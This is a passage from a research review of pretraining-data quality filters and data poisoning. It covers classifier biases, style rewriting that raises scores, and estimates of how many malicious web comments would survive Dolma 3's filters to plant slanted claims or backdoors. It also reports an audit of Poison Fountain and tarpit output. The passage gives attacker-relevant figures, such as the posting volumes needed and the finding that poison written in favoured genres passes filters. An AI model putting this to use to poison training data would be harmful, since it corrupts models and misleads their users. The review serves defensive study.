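To find the missing text, the group divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss kept falling on the highest-scoring parts but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring ones. Averaging all ten gives the U-shaped curve. The filter was therefore selecting web text that resembled some of KnowledgePile and discarding text that resembled the rest.

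Here, a trusted document can lose its influence because it reads too much like an ordinary web page. This is another difference from semi-verified learning, where every verified point counts as a sample of the distribution the learner should recover.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the loss is mostly beneficial, because the raw web is noisy and reference documents that resemble it are probably worse. They found that the high-scoring parts of KnowledgePile lie closer to ARC-Easy in sBert's representation. They also found that fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole corpus did not. These results show that the top tenth is more useful for ARC-Easy, but not that it is more accurate or better written. A correct answer in a chatty style could easily land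 in the bottom tenth.

The group also compared the classifier with CRISP, a form of importance sampling that sorts web pages into clusters and draws from each cluster according to its share of the reference corpus. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on pages chosen by CRISP predicted OpenOrca better, but models trained on pages chosen by the classifier did better on ARC-Easy. CRISP led to higher accuracy on ARC-Easy only when ARC-Easy was the reference corpus. A developer who chooses filters by benchmark score would therefore usually choose the classifier, even though CRISP imitates the reference corpus more faithfully.

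The researchers also tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text should still filter. They took the 20% of web pages closest to OpenOrca and treated them as a new, very large reference corpus. A model trained directly on these pages reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the new corpus as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1% of its selection reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering can improve on the reference corpus. That may be true, but 1% is also a much stricter selection than 20%, and stricter selection raised accuracy in most of their other experiments. A fairer comparison would have included the top 1% from the first classifier.

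The group identified page length as one irrelevant feature behind the scores. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, so the classifier trained on OpenOrca learned to score short pages highly. One attempt to adjust the lengths of the training examples left the bias in place, and another removed it. Unlike DSIR's preference for short pages, this bias came from the reference corpus, and the classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have it. The group had to look for this feature specifically, and there may well be others that are harder to recognise.

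### A test based on shuffled text

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality, which they call data-conditioning. A clean dataset passes the test relative to a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data does:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty).

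A perfect learner with unlimited data would always do best on the kind of text it was trained on, so clean data can give better results on other kinds of text only by being easier to learn from.

The researchers first controlled the quality of their data by shuffling the tokens within a chosen share of documents. Models trained on datasets with fewer shuffled documents mostly did better, even when tested on datasets with more of them. Models trained only on unshuffled text were an exception, presumably because they had no training on shuffled documents. In further tests on shuffled text, with models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the pattern changed only slightly with scale.

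Datasets that the classifier selected using OpenOrca as the reference did not follow this pattern. When the researchers split the web into separate bands by score, the bands had no consistent ranking from best to worst. Models trained on middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5% did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

They conclude from this that the classifier captures a limited notion of quality, "closely related to stylistic or domain similarity". The results are consistent with this conclusion but don't quite establish it. Shuffling destroys information in the same way in every document, whereas real web pages differ in many ways at once, so even a sensible ranking of them might fail the test. A perfect fact-checker's ranking might fail too, because a model trained only on pages stating that the Rhine is longer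 than the Elbe should predict pages that claim the opposite slightly worse than a model trained on those false pages. Failing the test therefore shows that the score doesn't behave like a measure of noise, but it is little evidence about whether the score responds to truth.

The models were also small, and the main accuracy results come from one test. Mohri and colleagues found that filtered text lost its advantage in larger models with enough training, so the benefit of strict filtering may not hold at every scale. Neither the derivation of the ratio nor the classifier's length bias depends on model size.

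### The same facts in the style of Wikipedia

None of these experiments changed a page's style while keeping its content fixed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tried to do this by having a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length.

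The researchers then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from the Nemotron-CC project, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. All three were trained to predict a language model's ratings of educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, so none was trained to identify Wikipedia text. They are built on the same network, which has 110 million parameters and processes at most 512 tokens at a time.

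| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

A score of 3 is a common cut-off, so the last column shows how many rejected pages the filter would now accept. The figures in the table come from the paper's main text, but they conflict with its abstract, where FineWeb-Edu's classifier reverses its decision on about 7% of pages. The paper's own table gives only mean scores, so it doesn't show which figure is right. Either way, the range across the three classifiers is 5–7%. At a cut-off of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier wrongly accepted about 1% of rewritten pages.

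These percentages count only pages that moved up. Rewriting would also move some pages down by chance, and the paper does not report how many. The mean rose, so the overall effect was upward, but the net change in the number of accepted pages could be smaller than 5–7%.

In one example from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, an enthusiastic review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite added a heading and changed "I" to "a user". A blog post inviting readers to reply with haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, while a lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, dropped to 4.15. The tea review is the most telling example, since it has no more educational value in the third person than in the first. Its new score is still just below 3, though it would reach 3 if the developer rounded scores to the nearest whole number.

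The researchers repeated the comparison with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples of 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, to check whether the effect was confined to certain subjects. The average score rose in all 26. The original pages' scores also varied widely by subject, with science among the highest, so a cut-off of 3 or 4 would over-represent some subjects regardless of style. Gururangan and colleagues had found a similar effect of topic in their copy of GPT-3's filter, which used a quite different kind of classifier.

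Much of Wikipedia's advantage with FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to come from presentation. *It's All Training* (2026) used the classifier to score 100 English documents from each of several datasets. Wikipedia text averaged 1.64 and FineWeb pages averaged 1.21, a gap of 0.43. Rewriting raised the average FineWeb page by 0.30, or about 70% of that gap. The samples are small, so the true share could be anywhere from half the gap to all of it, and the rewriting study may have scored long pages differently. Most Wikipedia text would presumably also fail a cut-off of 3, so sounding like an encyclopaedia is not enough to pass.

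### How much of the problem lies in the ratings

A small classifier might give too much weight to style on its own, or it might copy a language model that does so. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students on a master's course to rate 100 pages, with three students per page, using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to Llama 3. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so the researchers attribute a significant part of the problem to the language model's ratings.

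The gap on ordinary pages could be smaller than 0.77, though, because the sample was not typical. The researchers started with pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then chose among them to get an even spread of the language model's ratings from 0 to 5. Such a spread averages 2.5, about twice the average score of a FineWeb page, so the sample probably contains many pages that the language model had overrated by chance. The students would rate those pages lower than the model did even if their ratings were as high as the model's overall.

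The instructions themselves also reward presentation. A page can earn up to five points, added one at a time. A two-point page may be disorganised and incoherent, but the third point requires coherence, and the fourth is for "a clear and consistent writing style" with little irrelevant information. Tidying up a messy page can therefore legitimately raise its score. None of the five criteria requires the information to be correct.

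Better labels may help classifiers judge ordinary quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers agreed only weakly with human judgments on a hand-curated set of good and bad pages. The developers then labelled several hundred thousand documents and trained two new classifiers. Both beat the public ones on all three low-compute evaluations, and the ranking was the same when the developers trained language models on the selected data. *DataComp-LM* had found no such link between agreement with human judgments and training results, so the relationship may depend on what the annotators look for. Neither project tested its classifiers on planted falsehoods.

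### Whether rewriting makes a page better

A higher score after rewriting is a mistake only if the rewritten page is no more useful for training than the original, and there is good evidence that rewriting can make web text more useful. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's results over 12 benchmarks. They used FineWeb-Edu's scores to pick good pages (4 or 5) and poor ones (0 or 1).

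| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poor pages | 8.83 |
| Good pages | 11.82 |
| Half good pages, half good pages rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Half good pages, half poor pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |

Runs with different random seeds varied by no more than about half a point, so these differences are probably real. The last row is the most relevant to the tea review, because it shows that rewritten poor pages can help more than additional good pages do. However, the gain depended on the mixture, and the average was only 9.63 when Niklaus and colleagues combined the tutorials with poor pages instead of good ones. The Wikipedia-style rewrites started from good pages, so they are weaker evidence about what happened to FineWeb's low-scoring pages.

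Some of the higher scores that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz observed may therefore reflect a real improvement, since clearer text could be easier to learn from. This weakens their claim that the filter should not have admitted those pages. It gives much less support to using the filter as a defence against poisoning, because the rewriting instructions required every fact to be kept. If the original page contained a false claim, a faithful rewrite still contains it, in text that the filter scores more highly and that a model may learn from more easily.

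The rewriting may sometimes have changed the information too. For example, the rewritten lesson on binary code gained a closing sentence recommending it to educators, and the researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. Such additions could raise scores even without a change of style. They seem unlikely to explain a rise in every subject area, but nobody checked the 100,000 pairs for them.

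The evidence is also indirect for filters that use a reference corpus, because the classifiers in the rewriting experiment learned from a language model's ratings. The researchers did not test DCLM's fastText classifier, GPT-3's filter or DSIR. Rewording a page would probably change its score under word-based filters too, since they measure only words, but whether the score rose or fell would depend on the reference corpus. A Wikipedia-style rewrite might well lower a page's score under DCLM's classifier, whose examples of good text are instructions and conversational explanations.

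Neither group planted any poison, so their results give only a rough idea of how much would pass a quality filter. In the rewriting experiment, about 5–7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. If planted pages crossed the cut-off at the same rate, 500 to 700 out of 10,000 would get through, compared with the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the rewritten pages were a random mixture of reviews, advertisements and articles, whereas an attacker would choose the subject. An attacker may also control only a small part of a page, such as the comments below an article, so that someone else wrote most of the text being scored.

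## Malicious comments on ordinary pages, traced through Dolma 3's filters

Many websites publish comments from strangers below their articles, so an attacker can add text to a page without controlling the rest of it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page has comments, that text extraction keeps them, and that the page then passes the filters. They used the public filters of Dolma 3, the training dataset for the Olmo 3 models.

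### Cut-offs that depend on the topic

Dolma 3's quality classifier is a fastText model much like DCLM's. Its positive examples are DCLM's plus chatbot conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and WildChat, and its negative examples are 30 gigabytes of pages from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb.

The Allen Institute uses the scores differently, though. DCLM applied one cut-off to every page, whereas *Olmo 3* describes ranking pages within each of 24 topics and discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of each. A recipe therefore competes with other pages about food, and not with software tutorials that may read more like the reference corpus. Above the cut-off, pages with higher scores appear more often in training. If *x* is a page's position in its topic's ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the average number of copies is

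*f*(*x*) = *C*(*x* − 0.4)^*p* e^(λ(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and zero below that.

The institute chose *C*, *p* and λ for each topic so that the topic supplied the right number of tokens and no band of pages appeared more than seven times on average. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this approach worked better than any flat cut-off the institute tried, from the top 50% to the top 5%.

If 36 poisoned pages landed in a quality band that the developer repeats seven times, the model would train on poisoned text about 250 times, although copies of one page may be less effective than different pages. Other developers have started to repeat data this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar schedule with 20 quality tiers, modelled on Olmo 3's.

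### From a posted comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they edited stored copies of the pages, replacing the existing comments with malicious questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through text extraction and Dolma 3's filters. Separately, they posted a comment on their own private WordPress site and confirmed that it appeared in the extracted text.

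The table's last column shows how many randomly chosen pages an attacker would have to try for 250 to pass that stage and all earlier ones. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages tried for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 7,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 10,200 |
| Hand-written rules | 28.8% | 35,500 |
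| English test | 40.4% | 88,000 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 187,000 |

The rates for the stages multiply to about 0.13%. The classifier roughly doubles the number of pages the attacker needs, from about 90,000 to 190,000. The hand-written rules have a larger effect, multiplying the number by 3.5.

Pages with malicious comments passed the filters somewhat less often than ordinary pages. Only 11.6% of them passed both the rules and the English test, compared with about 15% of all documents in the institute's own run. If Graf's group used the cut-offs that discard the bottom 40% of each topic, 60% of ordinary pages would pass the classifier, compared with 47.1% of the pages with malicious comments.

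About 97% of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so an attacker could skip them and would need to post only about 6,300 comments, or 3,000 if there were no classifier. But the 250 documents in Souly's experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and would have to post about 210,000 to get them. Nobody has tested which measure applies to comments.

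Many sites also require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted them without one. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall probability would drop from 0.13% to 0.03%. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites may also have bot protections that the stored HTML doesn't show.

They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. That comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments, about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of August 2026's. Also, the 0.13% is a share of the crawl before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards.

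Passing the classifier does not guarantee that a page will be used in training either. Roughly 5.8 billion of Dolma 3's web documents were above the cut-off, but the final training mix used only 3.15 billion. Pages just above the cut-off were the most likely to be left out.

HalfLife gave a very different result for advertisements, which also let outsiders put content on other people's pages. Graf's group found more than a million advertising slots in stored HTML, but none contained a text advertisement. Most were empty placeholders that a browser fills when someone opens the page. When the group loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate embedded documents that text extraction does not read, and none of the text it could read came from advertisers. The poison never reached the classifier, so extraction was a far better defence here than the quality score.

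### Why the comment barely changes the score

Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters when the comments were malicious, compared with 7.2% when they were the original ones. Since the filters removed most of the pages even with their original comments, they removed most of the poison for reasons unrelated to its content.

Graf and colleagues conclude that the malicious comments had no significant effect on filtering, but there may still be a small one. If the test covered all of the roughly 4,400 sampled pages that had passed extraction, the gap in survival between malicious and natural comments would be about three standard errors. But they don't report the natural comments' survival at each stage, so the gap could come from the rules rather than the classifier.

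The classifier averages its word weights over the whole page, as DCLM's does, so a short malicious comment has little effect on the page's score.

The low cut-offs make a comment matter even less. In one of Graf's examples, the comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The whole page scored only 0.003, so it hardly resembled the reference corpus, but this was still well above the cut-off of about 0.00001 for its topic, education and jobs. Before conversion to scores, these are average weights of −5.8 and −11.5. If the comment made up 5% of the page, its weights would have to be more than 100 points lower on average to bring the page below the cut-off.

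The same arithmetic limits attackers, because adding a short comment can't get a page that scores far below the cut-off through the filter. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false facts, false accusations against public figures, and false statements about which company made a model, then revise them over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The revisions did not significantly increase survival, probably because the comments had little influence on the filters' decisions to begin with.

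A developer could score comments separately from the page, so that good text elsewhere no longer hides them. But Dolma 3's examples of good text are largely questions with helpful, confident answers, and the malicious comments had the same form, so a false answer might still score well.

### Rewriting pages instead of scoring them

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, to make the prose clearer. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They took the four kinds that Zhang and colleagues had studied, planted each in more than 250 pages that had passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

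| Poison | Pages | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Context extraction | 310 | Text repeated after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaking | 300 | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | 300 | Slanted claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting defended much better than the classifier did against poison that depends on exact strings. An attacker using gibberish would need about 80 times as many pages to get the same number past rewriting, and twice as many to get the same number past the classifier. An attacker using slanted claims would need only 1.5 times as many pages against rewriting, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a false claim. Many of the surviving claims lost their question-and-answer format, which only 34.3% of the rewritten pages kept.

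These figures measure what remained in the text, and Graf's group did not train models on the rewritten pages, so it is unclear how much the remaining poison would affect a model. The protection also depends on the developer discarding the original pages, because any poison in them would reach the model unchanged. But Niklaus and colleagues got their best results by mixing rewritten pages with original ones.

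A trusted corpus can also guide the rewriting. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, a program found the most similar examples in a benign corpus and showed them to the model doing the rewriting. The tests covered five backdoors that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, using four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing reduced this to 41.0%, and rewriting with safety instructions but no examples reduced it to 40.2%. Adding the benign examples reduced it to 30.7%.

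The trusted examples reduced the attack success rate by nearly ten percentage points, but almost a third of the attacks still worked. The added time was modest for fine-tuning, with the total running time rising from 4.7 minutes to 6.5 in one test, but rewriting trillions of tokens of web text is a much larger job. The trusted examples would also be unlikely to correct a false claim about a printer unless one of them contained the right information.

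### What surviving comments do to a model

Slanted claims were the poison most likely to survive rewriting, so Graf and colleagues used them in their training experiments. They wrote comparisons that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then trained models from scratch on Dolma 3 web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The comparisons made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the data. Finally, they instruction-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

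To measure the effect, the researchers took 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies and made a second version of each by swapping the names. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. An unbiased model should do so about half the time. The table gives results for poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant.

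| Parameters | Before tuning: clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | After tuning: clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
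| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the poison had a clear effect at every model size. At the lowest dose, the effect generally increased with size, but larger models also saw more poison because every model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The number of poisoned comments seems to explain much of the pattern. At about 50 tokens per comment, a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison and a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% each saw between 5,000 and 6,000 comments. Their preferences shifted by 11.1 and 9.5 percentage points, even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of ten. This agrees with Souly's finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage, although the poison here was a slanted claim with no trigger.

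Even the lowest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model amounts to about 10,000 comments. HalfLife estimates that an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments to get that many through the filters.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%, or 2.6 points. Those 2.6 points may well be noise, because there were few test comparisons. The larger model's remaining shift was also about the same at all three doses (2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points), whereas a real effect should probably have grown when the poison increased a hundredfold.

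The format made little difference before tuning. With the speaker labels removed, so that the poison read like ordinary prose, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points. After tuning, its preference for the attacker's choice was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

Tuning does not reliably remove poison. Slanted preferences survived it in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and command-line backdoors survived it in experiments by Hu and colleagues. Graf's group tested only one tuning recipe and three pairs of companies, on models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

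### Separating comments from the rest of the page

The most direct remedy is to treat comments differently during extraction. Graf and colleagues suggest removing them before the other filters run, or filtering them separately. This may need little new software. Dolma 3 extracts text with Resiliparse, whose *HTML2Text* function has a documented option that controls whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb-Edu, already handles comments separately. Removing comments would also discard useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to the amateur astronomer's instructions for cleaning a mirror.

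Graf's group also proposes filtering by provenance, or where the text came from. Developers could give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. By the group's counts, these pages make up less than 1% of the crawl, so little data would be lost. Hu and colleagues also recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they consider it more practical to monitor what a deployed agent does, because developers can't guarantee clean data.

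A third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag newly added comments. Honest comments are also new when first posted, so this can only identify text for closer inspection. Developers would also have to compare the copies before deduplication. Olmo 3's deduplication keeps the most recent of several nearly identical pages, so a copy with a new malicious comment could replace an older, clean one.

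Website owners can help as well, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf's count, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. None of the proposed remedies has been tested in the simulation, although HalfLife could in principle estimate how much each would reduce the survival rate.

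The estimates could change a lot in a different pipeline. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran DCLM's filters on the output of three text extractors and found that 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one extractor. Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's pipeline and note that large AI companies' crawlers may collect different pages than Common Crawl does.

Stripping comments would also do nothing about attackers who publish whole websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found pages from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The attacker writes the entire page on such sites, so the quality classifier scores only the attacker's text.

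## Deployed poisoning services and published attacks, run through public pipelines

Several tools that website owners now use against AI companies' crawlers generate the whole page, just as the owner of a propaganda site writes the whole page. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study led by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, ran the output of three such tools through public curation pipelines. In 11 of 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output, users asserted that it passes developers' filters, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

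### A poisoning service and two tarpits

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. A website owner who recognises an AI crawler can forward its request to the service, so that the crawler receives the service's output instead of a real page. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) attributes the project to people who work on AI. The service generates new output for every request, and its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

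Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by serving it generated pages that link to more generated pages. When the CISPA team crawled its own copy of Iocaine, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the team stopped after 1,500 requests. A similar site built from real text ran out of new addresses after 395 requests.

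Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample of real text. Short phrases read normally, but the sentences ramble. Iocaine's pages contain strings of words, titles and links, but no article text. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes it as a nonsense generator meant to make scraped text less useful, in the hope that scraping will stop being worth the money.

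### A hand audit of Poison Fountain

The CISPA team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. It set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable, which left 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents. In a sample of 50 text documents, 41 resembled technical documentation and 7 resembled news. One news item described a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. One code sample was syntactically valid but saved an empty value whenever there was a real one to save.

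Three researchers then read 322 supposedly poisoned documents and checked them for nonexistent functions, misused functions, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 219 documents (68.0%) and none in the other 103. The defect rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text, and the researchers agreed almost perfectly.

Language models were much worse at this. The team gave six of them the same definitions, and the best agreed with the human verdict on 80% of documents. Three models got the overall rate about right but flagged different documents. All six found less broken logic and less misuse of real functions than the people did, probably because finding those defects requires following a whole document. A language model that scores pages for educational value has a vaguer task, so it would presumably miss more.

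It is unclear how much harm these errors could do. None of the defects the readers confirmed appeared twice in the 2,000 documents, whereas all 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments taught a model the same response to the same trigger. A few hundred surviving Poison Fountain documents would contain a few hundred unrelated mistakes. Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate a lot of random junk, but the CISPA team did not train a model on the output to test whether they also tolerate this kind. The survival rates are still useful for judging filters, because a more focused attacker would also write fluent text with errors in it.

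### Survival in the text pipelines

The team rebuilt the web-text pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 (an older open dataset) and DCLM. All three use rules and deduplication, and DCLM's also uses the classifier trained on instructions and Reddit answers. The table gives the share of documents that survived each full pipeline.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
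| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

A larger share of Poison Fountain text than of the raw crawl survived FineWeb's and C4's filters, mainly because only 28.1% of the crawl sample was in English. Among crawled pages that passed the language test, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Compared with those pages, FineWeb's rules removed a considerably larger share of the poison, and C4's removed a slightly smaller share.

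The rebuilt DCLM pipeline kept only one of 968 poisoned documents (0.1%), but this is weaker evidence of a defence than it seems because the pipeline rejected nearly everything. It kept only three or four of 1,904 raw pages and 1.2% of pages that FineWeb's developers had already accepted.

A single formatting rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text that the filters removed. Technical documentation often fails this rule, whether or not it contains errors, because it is full of numbers, brackets and operators. C4 does not use the rule, which is consistent with its keeping half the text. If the same share applies to DCLM, the rule removed about 940 of the 967 rejected documents, and the other stages combined, including the classifier, removed about 27.

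To check whether the rule was removing poison specifically or documentation in general, the team ran 2,000 pages of real documentation from seven open-source projects through the same pipelines. FineWeb kept 0.3% of the real pages, compared with 1.6% of Poison Fountain's fake documentation.

These figures also imply that most of Poison Fountain's other text passed FineWeb's rules. If about 82% of the text is documentation, and 1.6% of that survives, then around 65% of the remaining 18% must survive to give the overall rate of 13.0%. This estimate is rough because the 82% comes from only 50 documents, but it suggests that fluent news with invented details passed more often than the average English web page.

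Filtering did not make the text more accurate. Of the 158 text documents the researchers had read, 69.6% were defective. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those (85.2%) were defective, though with so few documents the increase could be chance.

### DCLM's classifier without the rest of the pipeline

So little of the poison reached DCLM's classifier that the classifier has to be tested separately. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that the classifier alone scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. DCLM's developers meant to keep the top 10%, so the 11.2% is some evidence that the cut-off was set correctly.

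If a developer used only this classifier, Poison Fountain's share of the English text would nearly quadruple, so one document in 10,000 would become about one in 2,600. The errors in the poison probably did not raise its score. Documentation explains how to do things, as do the instructions and answers in DCLM's reference corpus, and correct documentation might well score just as highly. The comparison shows that the classifier prefers a genre the poison happened to share, and an attacker can choose to write poison in that genre.

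FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored Poison Fountain text slightly higher than ordinary FineWeb pages, with averages of 1.21 and 1.14. Both are far below the usual cut-off of 3, so the averages don't show how many documents a developer would keep.

DCLM's classifier rejected most of the incoherent Nepenthes pages that reached it, but it rejected ordinary English pages from the crawl at about the same rate. This is unsurprising, because the classifier uses nothing longer than a pair of words, and Markov text becomes obvious nonsense only over longer stretches.

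The classifier did worse on Iocaine, rating 89.7% of the output above the cut-off, eight times the rate for real English pages. This is probably because a list of suitable words can get a high average score without being grammatical. In the full pipeline, none of this output reached the classifier, because the language test removed 93.9% of it and the formatting rules removed the rest.

The clearest success for DCLM's classifier was against a third tarpit, built by a blogger. The tarpit's pages passed all the formatting rules, and only deduplication and DCLM's classifier rejected any of them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1%. The CISPA team also copied the format of these pages and filled it with its own Markov text. FineWeb kept 91.9% of the copies, while DCLM's classifier rejected all of them.

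Even here, it is unclear what the classifier responded to. The generator was trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose, so the classifier may have penalized the old-fashioned vocabulary. The team did not score the original book for comparison. Changing one feature of the page format at a time, with equally meaningless text, produced survival rates under FineWeb from 0% to 91.9%.

A perplexity filter using a small language model handled the Markov text much better, passing about 1% of Nepenthes pages once the HTML tags were removed. None of the four pipelines includes such a filter, and it would not help with Poison Fountain, whose text was more natural by this measure than FineWeb's real pages (median perplexity 31, compared with 42).

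### Code with valid syntax

The team also rebuilt the pipeline for StarCoder2, a set of code models. It removes near-copies, automatically generated files and files with odd formatting, and uses no reference corpus. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, 95.0% of raw files from GitHub, and 95.3% of The Stack, an already curated collection. The defective share of the audited code was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

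More thorough automatic checks might not have helped much. The code was syntactically valid 99.7% of the time, and only 3.0% of it had unresolvable imports, compared with 10.0% for The Stack. Finding most of the mistakes would require running the code or reading it carefully. The result also assumes that the code reaches public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers collected files from those rather than from web pages.

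### One tarpit page in FineWeb

A filter matters only if a crawler collects the poison first. The CISPA team found eight addresses where Reddit users had disclosed that a tool was serving generated pages, and searched for them in six of Common Crawl's monthly crawls from 2026. The crawls contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers run all three sites. An independent website that forwarded crawlers to Poison Fountain did not appear in the crawls, so there is little sign yet that the service reaches Common Crawl through its supporters' sites.

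Deduplication would remove few of these documents. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain generate different text at each address or for each request, and only 16 of their 525 captured pages were copies. The blogger's tarpit reused a small stock of pages, though, so deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55.

The released version of FineWeb ends with a crawl from June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but earlier crawls had already captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze. Two of those crawls captured 36 of the pages and contributed over 443 million documents to FineWeb. The team searched those documents and found one of the pages, with a capture time that matches Common Crawl's record to the second. The page mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

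One surviving page is harmless, but it supports the survival rates. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. At that rate, about one page out of 36 would survive.

### Published attacks beside their clean originals

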